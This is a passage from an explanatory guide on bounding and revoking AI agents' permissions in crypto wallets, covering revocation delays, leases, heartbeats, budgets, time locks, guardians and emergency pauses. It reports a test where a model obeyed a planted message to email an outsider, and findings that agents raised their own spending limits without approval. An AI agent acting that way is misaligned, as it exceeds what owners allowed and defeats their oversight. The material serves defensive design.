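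The window in this form would help Alice little, because her agent never trades more than 500 USDC, far below the threshold. Even with a lower threshold, the 13-minute window would be too short, because she would need 15 minutes after an instant alert to decide, sign and get the revocation included. To cover her full delay of 40 minutes, the window would have to last at least 200 blocks. By then, the price of ether may have moved so far that an honest swap fails too. A compulsory wait suits rare actions, such as withdrawals to a new address, much better than daily trading.

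The threshold also needs to apply to a running total, because an agent that may trade up to $10,000 without waiting can otherwise split a $50,000 trade into five and make them all within ten seconds.

To keep frequent trading fast, Ramil and colleagues let a verifier store the result of a permission check for a short time and discard it when a revocation notice arrives. Storing the result adds to the revocation delay. If the notice gets lost, the agent can keep acting until the stored result expires.

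### What can keep a revocation out of a block

A revocation can get stuck when the network is busy. Ethereum's base fee, the minimum price per unit of gas, can rise by up to 12.5% from one block to the next. If Alice sets her maximum fee at twice the current base fee, six full blocks, or 72 seconds, are enough to push the base fee above it, since 1.125⁶ is about 2.03. She should set a much higher maximum, for example 20 times the current base fee. She pays only the actual base fee plus a tip, so a high maximum doesn't increase what she pays when the network is quiet.

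The account also needs ether to pay transaction fees, and failed swaps can use up the small amount that Alice keeps there. She should therefore keep some ether at the separate address from which she revokes.

Block builders can also leave a transaction out deliberately. The guide *Hegotá*, on the Ethereum project's website, says the user's only remedy today is to wait and hope. The wait is usually short unless nearly all builders take part. If builders who produce 90% of blocks refuse Alice's revocation, and each slot is an independent draw, the average wait is ten slots, or two minutes. The chance that it takes more than 44 slots, and so misses the 8.8-minute deadline in Ramil and colleagues' example, is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%.

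On Solana, a validator normally produces four blocks in a row, which takes 0.8 seconds. If it ignores the revocation, the next validator may include it.

#### Inclusion lists

Ethereum's developers have designed a remedy called fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL). *EIP-7805*, by Thiery, d'Amato and colleagues, describes how a committee of validators is chosen in each slot to list transactions they see in the mempool. The next block must contain the listed transactions, and other validators vote only for blocks that do. The committee has 16 members in the *focil-devnet-0 spec*, the plan for a first test network in August 2026. One honest member who has seen Alice's revocation can be enough to get it into the block.

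FOCIL would supply much, but not all, of the guarantee missing from the challenge-window proof. A full block can leave out a listed transaction, so Alice still has to offer an adequate fee. The lists also don't fix the order of transactions within a block, so a builder could put her revocation right after the agent's swap. The committee sees only public transactions, so Alice would have to choose between the protection of the lists and the secrecy of private submission.

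She also can't count on this remedy soon. The Ethereum Foundation's *checkpoint 8* (2026) reports that the developers took FOCIL out of Glamsterdam to make that upgrade smaller. They made it the main feature of the next upgrade, Hegotá, which is expected in the second quarter of 2027, according to the project's guide. But on 26 November 2026 they debated dropping it from Hegotá too. Caspar Schwarz-Schilling of Ethlabs, who supports FOCIL, argued that protecting Ethereum against quantum computers should come first. The meeting ended without a decision, according to The Block.

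#### Forced inclusion on rollups

A rollup usually has a single sequencer, so waiting for the next block producer doesn't help. Many rollups therefore let users submit a transaction through a contract on Ethereum. If the sequencer ignores the transaction for long enough, the rollup's rules put it into the chain anyway.

On Arbitrum One, the standard delay is 24 hours, after which anyone can force the chain to include the transaction. On Base, it is 3,600 Ethereum blocks, or 12 hours. These figures date from 2025, and the operators or the rollup's governing body can change them, so an owner should check the current value. The revocation also has to be an ordinary transaction from an address that Alice's account recognises, because this route doesn't use bundlers.

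| Obstacle | Remedy | Delay | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of Ethereum's builders refuse | Wait for another builder | 2 minutes on average | Yes |
| Same | Inclusion lists | About one slot, unless the block is full | No |
| A Solana block producer refuses | Wait for the next one | About 1 second | Yes |
| Arbitrum One's sequencer refuses | Forced inclusion through Ethereum | Up to 24 hours | Yes |
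| Base's sequencer refuses | Forced inclusion through Ethereum | Up to 12 hours | Yes |

A complete outage delays revocation, but it also stops the agent, which limits the danger. When Base produced no blocks for 33 minutes on 5 August 2025, for example, an agent couldn't swap anything there. Prices elsewhere keep moving during an outage, which can hurt an owner with a loan or a leveraged position on the rollup. When the sequencer restarts, the agent's waiting orders may execute before the revocation.

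Selective censorship is worse. If a sequencer blocks only Alice's revocation, whether through a fault, a break-in or a legal order, the agent can keep trading until the forced transaction arrives. Adding 24 hours to her original 40 minutes raises her exposure to 1,000 USDC with a rolling limit. With a midnight reset it rises to 1,500, because the period can touch three calendar days. Without a limit, she could lose all 20,000, but the agent could have taken that in the first few minutes. An expiry date helps here because it ends the permission without any transaction from Alice.

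### What survives the revocation

Revoking the session key changes one entry in Alice's account. It doesn't touch permissions that other contracts have recorded.

Token allowances are the most common example. Cryptoast's *Lancement de Mythos* notes that an allowance can stay open until its owner revokes it, and that the exchange Balancer once urged all users of its older pools to revoke theirs immediately. Suppose Alice gave her exchange an allowance of 15,000 USDC at the start, enough for all 30 days. If the agent has swapped 1,500 USDC by the time she revokes its key, 13,500 of the allowance remains. An honest exchange won't use it, but if the exchange's code has a flaw that lets an attacker draw on users' allowances, Alice can lose 13,500 USDC even though no session key is active.

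She can prevent this in the account's code. For each swap, the account can grant an allowance for the exact amount, call the exchange and set the allowance back to zero, all in one transaction. This uses a little more gas but leaves no allowance in place between swaps.

Revocation has a less predictable effect on orders the agent has already signed, such as an offer to sell ether that somebody can accept next week. When the seller is a smart account, the exchange's contract normally checks the signature by calling a function of the account, defined by the standard ERC-1271. If that function checks whether Alice has revoked the key, the offer becomes invalid as soon as a block includes her revocation. If it checks only that the signature matches the key, the offer remains valid. An ordinary account has no such function, so Alice has to cancel the order at the exchange or wait for it to expire.

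Limits enforced by a signing service have the same problem. Deleting the agent's API key stops new signatures, but a transaction the service has already signed remains valid. If the wallet is an ordinary Ethereum account, the only way to cancel that transaction is to get another one with the same nonce into a block first.

Revoking an agent's key also leaves its positions open. If the agent has borrowed money or made a leveraged bet, nobody is left watching, and the price can move against the owner until the exchange closes the position at a loss. Alice's agent only swaps, so she is left with ether. Its price may fall, but nobody can force her to sell.

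| What remains | Where it is recorded | How the owner ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Token allowance | The token's contract | Set it to zero, separately for each token and recipient |
| Signed order | Often only with whoever holds a copy | Cancel it at the exchange, unless the account's code already rejects it |
| Signed transaction from an ordinary account | With whoever holds a copy | Use its nonce for another transaction |
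| Loan or leveraged position | The lender's or exchange's contract | Repay or close it |
| Another key that the agent added | The account itself | Revoke that key too |

A smart account can do much of this cleanup in a single transaction, but if one of the calls fails, for example because an exchange has paused its contract, the whole transaction may revert and leave the session key active. Alice should therefore revoke the key in a separate transaction and check that a block has included that transaction before she deals with the rest.

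## Permissions that expire or run out by themselves

An owner who is ill, asleep or offline can't send a revocation, and a revocation that is sent still has to be included by a block builder or sequencer. A permission can also end without any message. The simplest way is to set a fixed time limit, such as the 30 days in Alice's rule, which nobody can extend by holding back a transaction. MetaMask gives developers a similar example, in which a timestamp rule ends a permission to spend up to 10 USDC after seven days.

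A distant end date doesn't help much. If Alice loses her master key on the first day, her agent can still swap 15,000 USDC over the next month. Abba Baba, which makes software for agents that pay through escrow contracts, cut the default lifetime of its session keys from 24 hours to one. It also added an on-chain limit of 0.01 ether on the gas each key can use, which limits the loss if a thief sets inflated fees. An expired key doesn't need to be revoked, as the company says, but a token allowance or signed order made with the key can outlast it.

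### Leases

A lease is a short-lived permission that the owner can extend. Suppose the owner renews it every τ seconds, and each renewal makes it valid for L seconds from that moment. If the owner disappears, the agent keeps its authority for L seconds if the lease was just renewed, and for L − τ seconds if it was just about to be. The average is L − τ/2 seconds if the owner is equally likely to disappear at any moment.

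| Lifetime L | Renewal every | Renewals a day | Longest time without an owner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 seconds | 3,600 seconds | 24 | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 900 seconds | 96 | 60 minutes | 52.5 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 300 seconds | 288 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 75 seconds | 1,152 | 5 minutes | about 4.4 minutes |

Renewing a lease only once per lifetime keeps the number of renewals low, but a single late renewal stops the agent. With four renewals per lifetime, two in a row can fail and the third still arrives in time. However, the agent then keeps its permission for longer on average after renewals stop, because the lease normally has most of its life left.

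If every renewal is a transaction, keeping a five-minute lease active costs at least 288 transaction fees a day. Alice can avoid these fees by signing a message with the new end time. The agent attaches the message to its next swap, and her account checks it. She shouldn't sign several of these messages in advance, because the agent could keep them and use them to renew its own lease.

Somebody or something also has to sign renewals at all hours. A program can do it, but if it renews without any checks, it will renew a hijacked agent's lease too. The program also needs a key that is always online. Abba Baba advises owners to keep the master key in a vault, yet its sample code loads that key from an environment variable, a setting on the machine that runs the program. The same page lists compromised environment variables as a way for session keys to leak. An owner who runs this sample alongside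 the agent every hour to protect a session key could expose the master key.

A separate renewal key would be safer. Alice's account could accept it only for extending the existing permission by up to L seconds, so anyone who stole it could keep extending the agent's permission but couldn't spend anything or widen its scope.

Alice can use a one-week lease instead of a five-minute one because her agent swaps only once a day. With a rolling daily limit, the agent could swap at most 3,500 USDC after her last renewal, and she would have to renew only four times in 30 days.

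*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a much shorter lease, which ends with the step of the task that needs it. A small language model, Qwen2 7B, worked through a simulated email task. After sending the one approved email, it received a planted message requesting that it send another to an outsider. The agent sent the second email in all nine attacked runs with longer-lasting permissions, but in none of the three with step leases, because its permission to send had already ended. It completed its real task in every run. However, the permission required for each step was specified in advance in the test, whereas outside a test somebody has to work it out. This is easy for a swap, where an exact token allowance that Alice's account cancels in the same transaction already works like a step lease.

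### A regular signal from the owner

Renewals can also take the form of a heartbeat, a signed signal that the agent must attach to everything it does. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes such a scheme for a "parent" agent and the agents it has created, but an owner's program could take the parent's place. It works as follows:

1. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a message containing the number of the current 10-second slot.
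2. To use a service, the agent signs the latest heartbeat together with a random number that the service has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from replaying the request.
3. The service checks both signatures and that the heartbeat belongs to this parent. It rejects heartbeats more than three slots old.

The service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can enforce the limit even when it is cut off from the network. If the parent signs at the beginning of slot 0 and then stops, the heartbeat works until the end of slot 3, 40 seconds later. In general, the longest delay before the service rejects the last heartbeat is W + Δ + ε, where W is the permitted age (30 seconds), Δ is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the clock error. Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds. When the service's clock was 30 seconds slow, the delay grew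 to 70 seconds. If the clock is fast, the service rejects valid heartbeats.

Nodes on a blockchain all use the time recorded in the block, so this kind of clock mismatch can't occur. But 40 seconds is only about three blocks on Ethereum, so many legitimate swaps would arrive too late. A limit of several minutes would be more practical there.

In another test, Deochake shut down the parent of five working agents. With ordinary one-hour access tokens, the agents made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds that the test measured. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 calls in a full hour. With heartbeats, set to a shorter limit of 20 seconds for this test, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Most of the improvement comes from replacing an hour with less than a minute. A 40-second token would set nearly the same limit, but each agent would have to keep fetching new tokens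 from a central server.

The scheme doesn't detect a bad agent. The heartbeats continue until somebody notices and stops the parent, so the owner's exposure still includes all the time it takes to notice. A thief with the parent's heartbeat key can also keep signing heartbeats until the services receive a message to reject that key. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) says the scheme bounds the delay only if its assumptions about clocks and keys hold.

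An entry on HackQuest describes an on-chain version called RevGuard, which its developers built during a hackathon and put on an Arbitrum test network. Its contract ends an agent's permission when the owner stops sending regular signals, or heartbeats, and the developers say this works even if the sequencer censors transactions. That makes sense, because a sequencer can block a revocation but can't forge a heartbeat. If the contract allowed one hour without a heartbeat, the permission would end 23 hours before the standard deadline for forcing a revocation into Arbitrum One. But a sequencer that blocks heartbeats could also end an honest agent's permission.

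Crypto exchanges have offered trading programs a related tool. Kraken's *Dead man's switch* cancels all of a user's open orders when a countdown reaches zero. The exchange recommends restarting a 60-second countdown every 15 to 20 seconds, so that a brief network failure does no harm. By the formula above, orders would stay open for an average of 50 to 52.5 seconds after a program crashes. Chainstack documents the same feature on Hyperliquid, a decentralised exchange.

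These switches protect against crashes but are less useful against a hijacked agent. The trading program sends the signal, so a thief who controls the program can keep resetting the countdown. A signal shows the owner's consent only if the agent can't send it. Even after the exchange has cancelled the orders, the program's key can place new ones.

### Budgets of actions and money

The faster an agent works, the more damage it can do before a time limit expires. At one action every two seconds, an agent can take 1,800 actions during a one-hour lease and 150 during a five-minute lease. A budget of 50 actions caps the total at any speed. At the same rate, the agent would use up that budget in 100 seconds, and an agent ten times as fast would use it up in 10.

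For slow agents, the deadline is the tighter limit. Alice's agent makes one swap a day, so it would need 50 days to use a budget of 50, which is longer than its permission lasts. An owner can therefore set both a deadline and a budget. If v is the agent's speed, L the time left on its lease and n the number of actions left in its budget, it can take at most min(v · L, n) more actions. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) bases its leases on a budget of protected actions instead of a deadline, but notes that a deployment can combine the two.

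A single action can still be enough to empty an account. MetaMask's `limitedCalls` rule for developers caps how often an agent can use a permission. The sample in the documentation permits one call, either a token transfer or a new token allowance, with no maximum amount. If someone used the sample unchanged for a real token, the agent could use that one call to give a stranger access to the entire balance.

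A budget in money avoids this. Alongside the daily limit of 500 USDC, Alice could set a total limit of 1,500 USDC that wouldn't refill until she topped it up. If she disappeared, her agent could make three full daily swaps and then would have to stop.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) refines this by charging each action only for the loss expected to remain after any recovery. Suppose Alice's account guarantees a price within 1% of the market. A swap of 400 USDC uses at most 4 USDC of her budget, while a transfer of 400 USDC to a stranger uses 400. A budget of 20 USDC therefore allows five such swaps but not the transfer. According to the paper, this budget lets agents do more useful work than an equally safe flat cap. But somebody has to estimate the losses, and an agent could misdescribe an action or split it into smaller ones to stay within the budget. On a blockchain, the estimate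 for a swap again depends on a reference price.

### Credentials as stale copies

Processors often work on their own copies of data from a shared memory. When one processor changes the data, the other copies become stale, and chip designers have developed several ways of dealing with this. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, applies the same idea to credentials. A credential is a copy of a permission, and its issuer may have withdrawn the original in the meantime. The paper compares four strategies:

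| Strategy | How the agent loses its authority | Most unauthorised actions after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | A central service notifies every holder of the credential | v × network delay |
| Periodic check | The holder regularly asks the service whether the credential is still valid | v × (network delay + time between checks) |
| Lease | The credential expires | v × lifetime |
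| Action budget | After n actions, the agent has to ask for a new credential | n |

Parakhin simulated these strategies in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. The first has ten payment agents linked by three levels of delegation. In the second, one agent updates customer records at 100 actions per time step. In the third, an agent suddenly begins taking 12 actions per step, and a monitoring program revokes its authority. The table gives the average number of unauthorised actions.

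| Scenario | Immediate notice | Periodic check | Lease | Action budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Customer records | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Sudden burst | 108 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16 |

The large differences follow mostly from the settings. In the second scenario, the lease lasts 60 steps and the budget is 50 actions, so the results were certain beforehand: 100 × 60 = 6,000 actions under the lease and 50 under the budget. In the third, the lease lasts 3,000 steps but the simulation ends after 300, so the lease could not expire and the 2,950.8 actions mainly reflect when the simulation stopped. In the payments scenario, the timing favoured the lease, which lasted 120 steps and had only 20 left when the revocation came at step 100.

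The success of periodic checks in the third scenario is also doubtful. A message there takes 10 steps to cross the network, yet the checks detected the revocation within about two. The simulation apparently delayed notices but not checks. The second scenario has a similar problem. The formula gives a maximum of 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800 actions for periodic checks, but Parakhin uses a network delay of 1 instead of 5 and reports an exact match with the observed 2,400.

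A simulation like this can test whether a set of rules works as intended, and sometimes reveals effects that are hard to foresee. In the payments scenario, for example, the result for action budgets varied widely between runs because the agents used up their budgets at different times. The simulation can't show how often real agents go wrong, how long real messages take or how much harm each action does. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging actions within the budget.

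The case for action budgets doesn't depend on the simulation. An agent that needs a new credential after 50 actions can't take a 51st if the issuer refuses. But the limit applies to each credential separately, so ten agents with budgets of 60 actions each could still take 600 in total.

Alice's account reads its own record of revoked keys before every swap, so it never relies on a stale copy. Stale copies become a problem when the program that checks a permission is separate from the record of it, as it can be with a signing service or a contract on another chain.

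### Cached checks

He and Yu (2026, *Sovereign Execution Broker*) built and tested a cloud computing system in which a program called a broker changes servers for AI agents, which have no credentials to make such changes themselves. Every approved action carries the number of the revocation period in which it was approved. To revoke approvals, an operator raises the number, and the broker rejects any approval with an older one. This also cancels the approvals of agents that have done nothing wrong, so they have to apply again.

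The broker fetches the current number from a central service every 5 seconds and uses a cached copy in between. If the operator raises the number just after a fetch, the broker uses the old one for almost 5 seconds; if it happens just before the next fetch, the delay is close to zero. The delay should therefore average 2.5 seconds and never exceed 5. The measured delays were 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 at most, and the network and processing account for the difference. A faster processor would hardly change these figures. Fetching every second would cut them to about 0.6 and 1.2 seconds, but with 1,000 brokers the central service would have to answer 1,000 requests a second instead of 200.

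The broker could also make a fresh request before every action instead of reading the cache. In the tests, a request typically took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 0.03 for reading the cache. The broker's other work already added about 28 milliseconds to a change on Kubernetes, a system for managing software on many machines. Making a request every time would remove nearly all of the delay, which is probably worth 2.4 milliseconds in a small installation like the one tested, with three copies of the broker. A cache is more useful in a large installation, where answering every request can overload a central service.

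The 5.2 seconds apply only to requests that haven't yet passed the broker. To make a change on Amazon's cloud, the broker obtains a temporary credential that lasts at least 900 seconds. Raising the number doesn't cancel this credential, so a thief may be able to use it for up to 15 minutes within its narrow scope. A measured revocation time is therefore useful only if the owner knows which other credentials are still valid.

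### The cost of failing closed

A system fails closed if it refuses everything when it can't confirm that a permission is still valid. The Sovereign Execution Broker does this once its cache is more than 5 seconds old and the central service is unreachable. This prevents an attacker from keeping a revoked agent working by cutting the connection, but it also lets the attacker stop an honest agent that way. With Deochake's heartbeats, honest agents stop after about 40 seconds without a signal, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work.

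Occasional lost messages do little harm. In Deochake's simulation, a 10% loss rate led services to reject 0.15% of honest requests. However, the simulation dropped each message independently, while a real outage can stop all messages for minutes or hours.

For Alice's agent, an interruption only means a missed swap, but it matters more if an agent manages a loan. Suppose the agent has deposited ether worth 10,000 USDC and borrowed 6,000 USDC. The lender can sell the ether once the debt exceeds 80% of its value, which happens if the ether falls more than 25%, to below 7,500 USDC. With a valid permission, the agent could repay 2,000 USDC in time, lowering that threshold to 5,000 USDC. If the permission has lapsed, nobody repays and the lender can sell the ether. With a 5% penalty on the debt, Alice loses 300 USDC, even though neither she nor the agent has made a mistake.

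A grace period makes such accidents less likely, but it gives a bad agent the same extra time. In Deochake's scheme, each additional slot adds 10 seconds to the maximum delay. The scheme by He and Yu instead lets an authorised person approve an action in an emergency that the broker would otherwise refuse, which only helps if that person is available and understands the loan.

An agent can also lose its authority in stages. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that an agent always keep a small baseline of permissions and lease anything beyond it. It pays for these leases from a budget that refills over time, and stronger permissions cost more. For example, the right to read could have a weight of 1, the right to write 3 and the right to change settings 9. When a lease or the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline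 instead of losing everything. The researchers have not tested the proposal, but the baseline is a good fit for loans. If Alice's agent could borrow, her account might use these stages:

| Time since Alice's last renewal | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 day | Swap, borrow and repay within its limits |
| 1 to 7 days | Cancel orders, repay Alice's debts and close her positions |
| More than 7 days | Nothing |

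The second stage needs limits too. Many lending contracts let the payer choose whose debt to repay, so a hijacked agent could use Alice's USDC to pay off a thief's loan unless her account checks who the borrower is. Closing a position can also involve a sale, so the price condition must still apply after the full permission ends.

Cancelling orders can also do harm. A trader may have placed an order to sell automatically if the price falls too far. A switch that cancels all open orders, like Kraken's, would presumably cancel it too, leaving the position unprotected. For an agent with open positions, the account or exchange should keep orders that can only reduce a position and cancel only those that could increase it.

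## Who may stop an agent or change its limits

Each limit on Alice's agent is only as strong as the procedure for changing it. The agent's session key lets it swap up to 500 USDC a day. If the same key could change the daily limit, the agent could raise it to 20,000 USDC and spend the whole account in one swap. A thief who can change the limits can therefore take much more than one who can only trade within them. Agents can misuse this power too. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that AI agents in its tests often raised their own spending limits without a human's approval.

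*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that tasks with irreversible effects, such as financial trades, need stricter safeguards than reversible ones. Alice can reverse a change to a limit, but not a swap that her agent has made under the new limit. She can therefore lose money permanently if she raises a limit by mistake, whereas lowering one by mistake makes her agent miss some swaps.

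### Stopping at once, loosening slowly

This difference suggests an asymmetric rule. One key is enough to stop the agent or tighten its limits, and the change takes effect as soon as a block includes it. Several people must approve a looser limit, which then takes effect only after a time lock, a compulsory wait that starts when the change is announced. During the wait, anyone can read the announced change on the chain, and the owner can cancel it.

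The account's code needs a definition of "tighten". A new policy is tighter if it allows no transaction that the old one would have denied. Lowering the daily limit from 500 to 300 USDC meets this definition, unless the same change also adds a second exchange. Replacing the named exchange with a safer one counts as loosening, because the old policy would have denied transactions on the new exchange. Resetting the day's spending counter is also loosening, even though the limit stays the same. Code can't easily compare two arbitrary policies, but it can compare a short list of fields one by one and treat anything it doesn't recognise as loosening.

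The time lock must be longer than the time the owner needs to notice an announcement and cancel it. Alice checks her account only in the evening, so she may need slightly more than 24 hours. A 48-hour time lock is long enough for this, but not if she stops checking while on holiday.

Starknet Agentic's account contract follows part of the rule. Its owner can revoke all session keys in a single transaction, and can cancel an upgrade to the contract's code during a waiting period before it takes effect. But the default wait is only 300 seconds, far less than the 40 minutes Alice needed to revoke a key even with an early warning. The owner's key can also register a new session key with no spending limit, and the documentation describes no wait for that, so a thief with the owner's key would not need an upgrade to escape spending limits.

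### A guardian for Alice's account

To apply the rule fully, Alice has to give up the master key, because anyone who stole it could ignore every time lock. Suppose her account instead recognises three approval keys, held by Alice, her brother and her accountant. A monitoring company acts as the guardian, a party that can freeze the account but can't spend from it.

| Action | Who has to approve | When it takes effect |
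|---|---|---|
| Revoke the session key or lower a limit | Alice | At inclusion |
| Send all the money to Alice's savings address | Alice | At inclusion |
| Freeze the account | Alice or the guardian | At inclusion, for up to 7 days |
| End a freeze early | Two of the three key holders | At inclusion |
| Raise a limit, permit another contract or add a session key | Two of the three | After 48 hours |
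| Replace the guardian, an approval key or the savings address, or shorten the time lock | Two of the three | After 48 hours |

The savings address lets Alice rescue her money without waiting for anyone. A thief with her approval key could do the same, but would only move the money to another of her own addresses. Ending a freeze early loosens restrictions, but it needs no time lock here because it only restores limits the key holders already approved. In the Bankr incident, by contrast, a membership token had reportedly widened the wallet's transfer rights before the theft, and a 48-hour wait would have given somebody a chance to notice.

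If Alice's key alone could cancel any announced change, a thief who had the key could keep cancelling its replacement. The account should therefore not let a key cancel its own replacement.

The guardian could also abuse its power by freezing the account repeatedly and demanding money to stop. A freeze on Alice's account therefore ends after seven days, and the guardian can't start another until two key holders permit it. Seven days is long enough to replace a stolen key, which takes 48 hours once two people have agreed.

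Lido, a service that stakes ether for its users, limits its emergency powers in a similar way. Its *GateSeal* describes a panic button that pauses a set of contracts for a limited time, works only once and expires if unused. Its *Circuit breaker* sets an initial pause of 21 days, based on the time a full decision can take: about 10 days for two consecutive votes, 4 days for a time lock, and 7 days for analysis and coordination.

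Like an expired permission, a freeze should still leave some actions open, such as repaying a loan.

### From one key to a whole chain

Other parties can stop an agent too, often along with many people who have nothing to do with it.

| Power | Who holds it | How fast it works | Whom else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke one key | The owner | At inclusion | Nobody |
| Freeze an account | The owner or a guardian | At inclusion | The owner and any other agents on the account |
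| Pause a contract | Its developers or an emergency committee | About 20 minutes after the first alert at Balancer | Everyone who uses the contract |
| Freeze a token at one address | The token's issuer | Often hours after the first public step at Tether | Everyone whose money is at that address |
| Halt a chain | Its validators, acting together | About two hours at Berachain | Everyone on the chain |

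A single switch can pause a contract. Chainlink's *PausePolicy* describes one that makes a contract reject every call to its protected functions, whatever its other rules allow. If Alice's exchange used such a switch, her agent's honest swaps would fail along with everyone else's.

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) examined 52 well-documented uses of emergency powers. Small groups of key holders typically took about 30 minutes to contain a problem, appointed committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. Committees nonetheless had a higher average containment score than key holders, at 54.4% compared with 38.0%. Votes scored 87.8%, but on only five cases, some of which were recoveries of money that others had already frozen. The groups dealt with different kinds of attack, so the scores can't show which arrangement is best.

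Narrow powers, which restrict single accounts or functions, did about as well as broad powers over whole contracts and chains. Narrow restrictions took a median of 90 minutes and had an average score of 43.5%, compared with 114 minutes and 40.4% for broad ones. Since narrow powers also disturb fewer people, there is good reason to build them in advance.

But funds can still leave an account if the freeze is too narrow. After the Balancer theft described below, the company behind the Sonic chain froze suspected addresses within two hours. The attacker had signed approvals that let a different address move the tokens, and 78.5% of the funds were lost. Funds could leave Alice's account in a similar way if a freeze blocked its transactions but not its signed orders.

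### Tether's public warning

Tether issues USDT, the largest dollar token, and can freeze it at any address. On Ethereum, a freeze needs several signatures. One signer submits it to a shared contract, where everyone can read it, and it takes effect only once enough other signers approve it. The target can move the money in the meantime.

*Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports 116 episodes on Ethereum up to August 2025 in which money left an address during this interval. They totalled $73.7 million, and the median delay was 5.3 hours. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals An Analytical Report* (2025) puts the total for Ethereum and the Tron blockchain at more than $78 million. CoinGape's *USDT Issuer Tether Under Fire for Multi-Sig Lag Enabling Crypto Laundering* splits that total into $28.5 million on Ethereum and $49.6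 million on Tron.

The two figures for Ethereum are far apart. Wu and colleagues' data run a few months longer, but this may not explain the whole difference. Neither figure shows how many owners had seen the warning. The 44-minute delay that reports often mention comes from a single example on Tron.

After the last approval, the freeze still has to get into a block. In one case from Wu and colleagues, a freeze reached the mempool 22 minutes before the target's transfer, but its fee was too low. The transfer entered a block within 10 seconds and moved 100,000 USDT, while the freeze waited more than three hours. Eight other freezes failed because they ran out of gas. Such close races are rare. Wu and colleagues found nine that ended within about four minutes of the freeze, involving a median of $3.8 million.

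Circle freezes USDC in a single step, so there is no public warning beforehand. But a one-step freeze evidently often comes too late as well, since 18.7% of the frozen USDC addresses in the study were already empty, compared with 7.3% of the USDT addresses. The USDC sample of 123 addresses is too small to show that Circle is slower.

Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026) concludes that the success of Tether's freezes depends almost entirely on speed. On Ethereum, 41% of the incoming money had already left addresses frozen within a week of their first receipt, compared with 88% for addresses frozen after more than six months. But Bitquery acknowledges that these figures include ordinary spending. Within half a year, people normally spend much of the money an address receives, so the figures probably exaggerate how much a faster freeze would save.

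Tether's procedure delays stopping, which the asymmetric rule would not do. Tether could avoid the warning by collecting the approvals privately and publishing them in one transaction. Letting a single employee freeze addresses would be faster still, but more dangerous than Alice's arrangement. Alice chose her guardian, who can freeze only her account, while a careless or bribed Tether employee could freeze any customer's money.

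### The Cetus theft on Sui

On 22 May 2025, an attacker took $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, according to Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. The validators then froze the $162 million still held at the attacker's two addresses by refusing to process transactions from them. *Sui Foundation stays neutral as $162m hack recovery goes to vote*, from iTiger, reports that about $60 million had left the chain before the freeze began. Each validator decided for itself whether to take part in the freeze.

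This kept the money where it was but couldn't return it. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) describes the next step, a vote on a one-off change to the protocol. The change let a chosen address act in place of the attacker's addresses for only two specified transactions. Validators voted in proportion to their stake, and the Foundation's own stake didn't count. To pass, the change needed validators with more than half of the stake to vote yes or no, and more stake in favour than against. Voting ran from 27 to 29 May, and 90.9% of the stake was in favour.

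Sui's response came close to the asymmetric rule, because validators could freeze the money quickly but needed a public vote to move it. The Foundation's plan then put the money under six keys, and payments required signatures from four of them. Cetus, the Foundation and the auditor OtterSec held two keys each. Cetus was supposed to propose payments and OtterSec to check them, but Cetus and the Foundation together had enough keys to pay out the money without OtterSec.

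### Balancer's expired pause

The developers of Balancer, an exchange whose users put tokens into shared pools, limited their own emergency power from the start. According to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*, they could pause version 2 only in its first three months, after which it became "unstoppable". Users could still withdraw their money during a pause. The contract code on Sourcify sets a 90-day window and a 30-day buffer.

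Balancer couldn't pause all the pools affected by an earlier vulnerability. The forum proposal *Payload PR* argues that pausing them all could have prevented any losses. Balancer therefore gave a newer type of pool, v6, a pause window of four years and a buffer of 180 days, but left the older v5 pools unchanged.

On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error in Balancer's v5 and v6 pools. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that the security company Hypernative's emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that every v6 pool Balancer could pause was frozen a minute later. The period for pausing the v5 pools had expired, so nobody could pause them while the attackers went from pool to pool. After about two hours, the validators of Berachain, one of the affected chains, halted it entirely.

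Estimates of the loss vary because they count different things. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* summarises Balancer's own review, in which $121.1 million was affected, $45.7 million was recovered or protected and $75.4 million remained with the attackers. The article calls the whole $121.1 million stolen, but that total includes $19.3 million that the pause kept in the v6 pools. The remaining amount, about $101.8 million, left the pools, though friendly hackers took part of it to keep it safe. That figure agrees with Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), which puts the theft at more than $100 million on nine networks. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) gives more than $125 million, but also counts losses from other projects that had copied Balancer's software.

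A working pause on the v5 pools would probably have saved much of this money, though not what the attackers took in the first 20 minutes. The staking service StakeWise recovered about $20 million by destroying its own tokens in the attacker's wallet and issuing new ones, a power that seven parties controlled jointly. According to Elem and Talmon, StakeWise's team later started a vote on giving up that power.

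### Automatic circuit breakers

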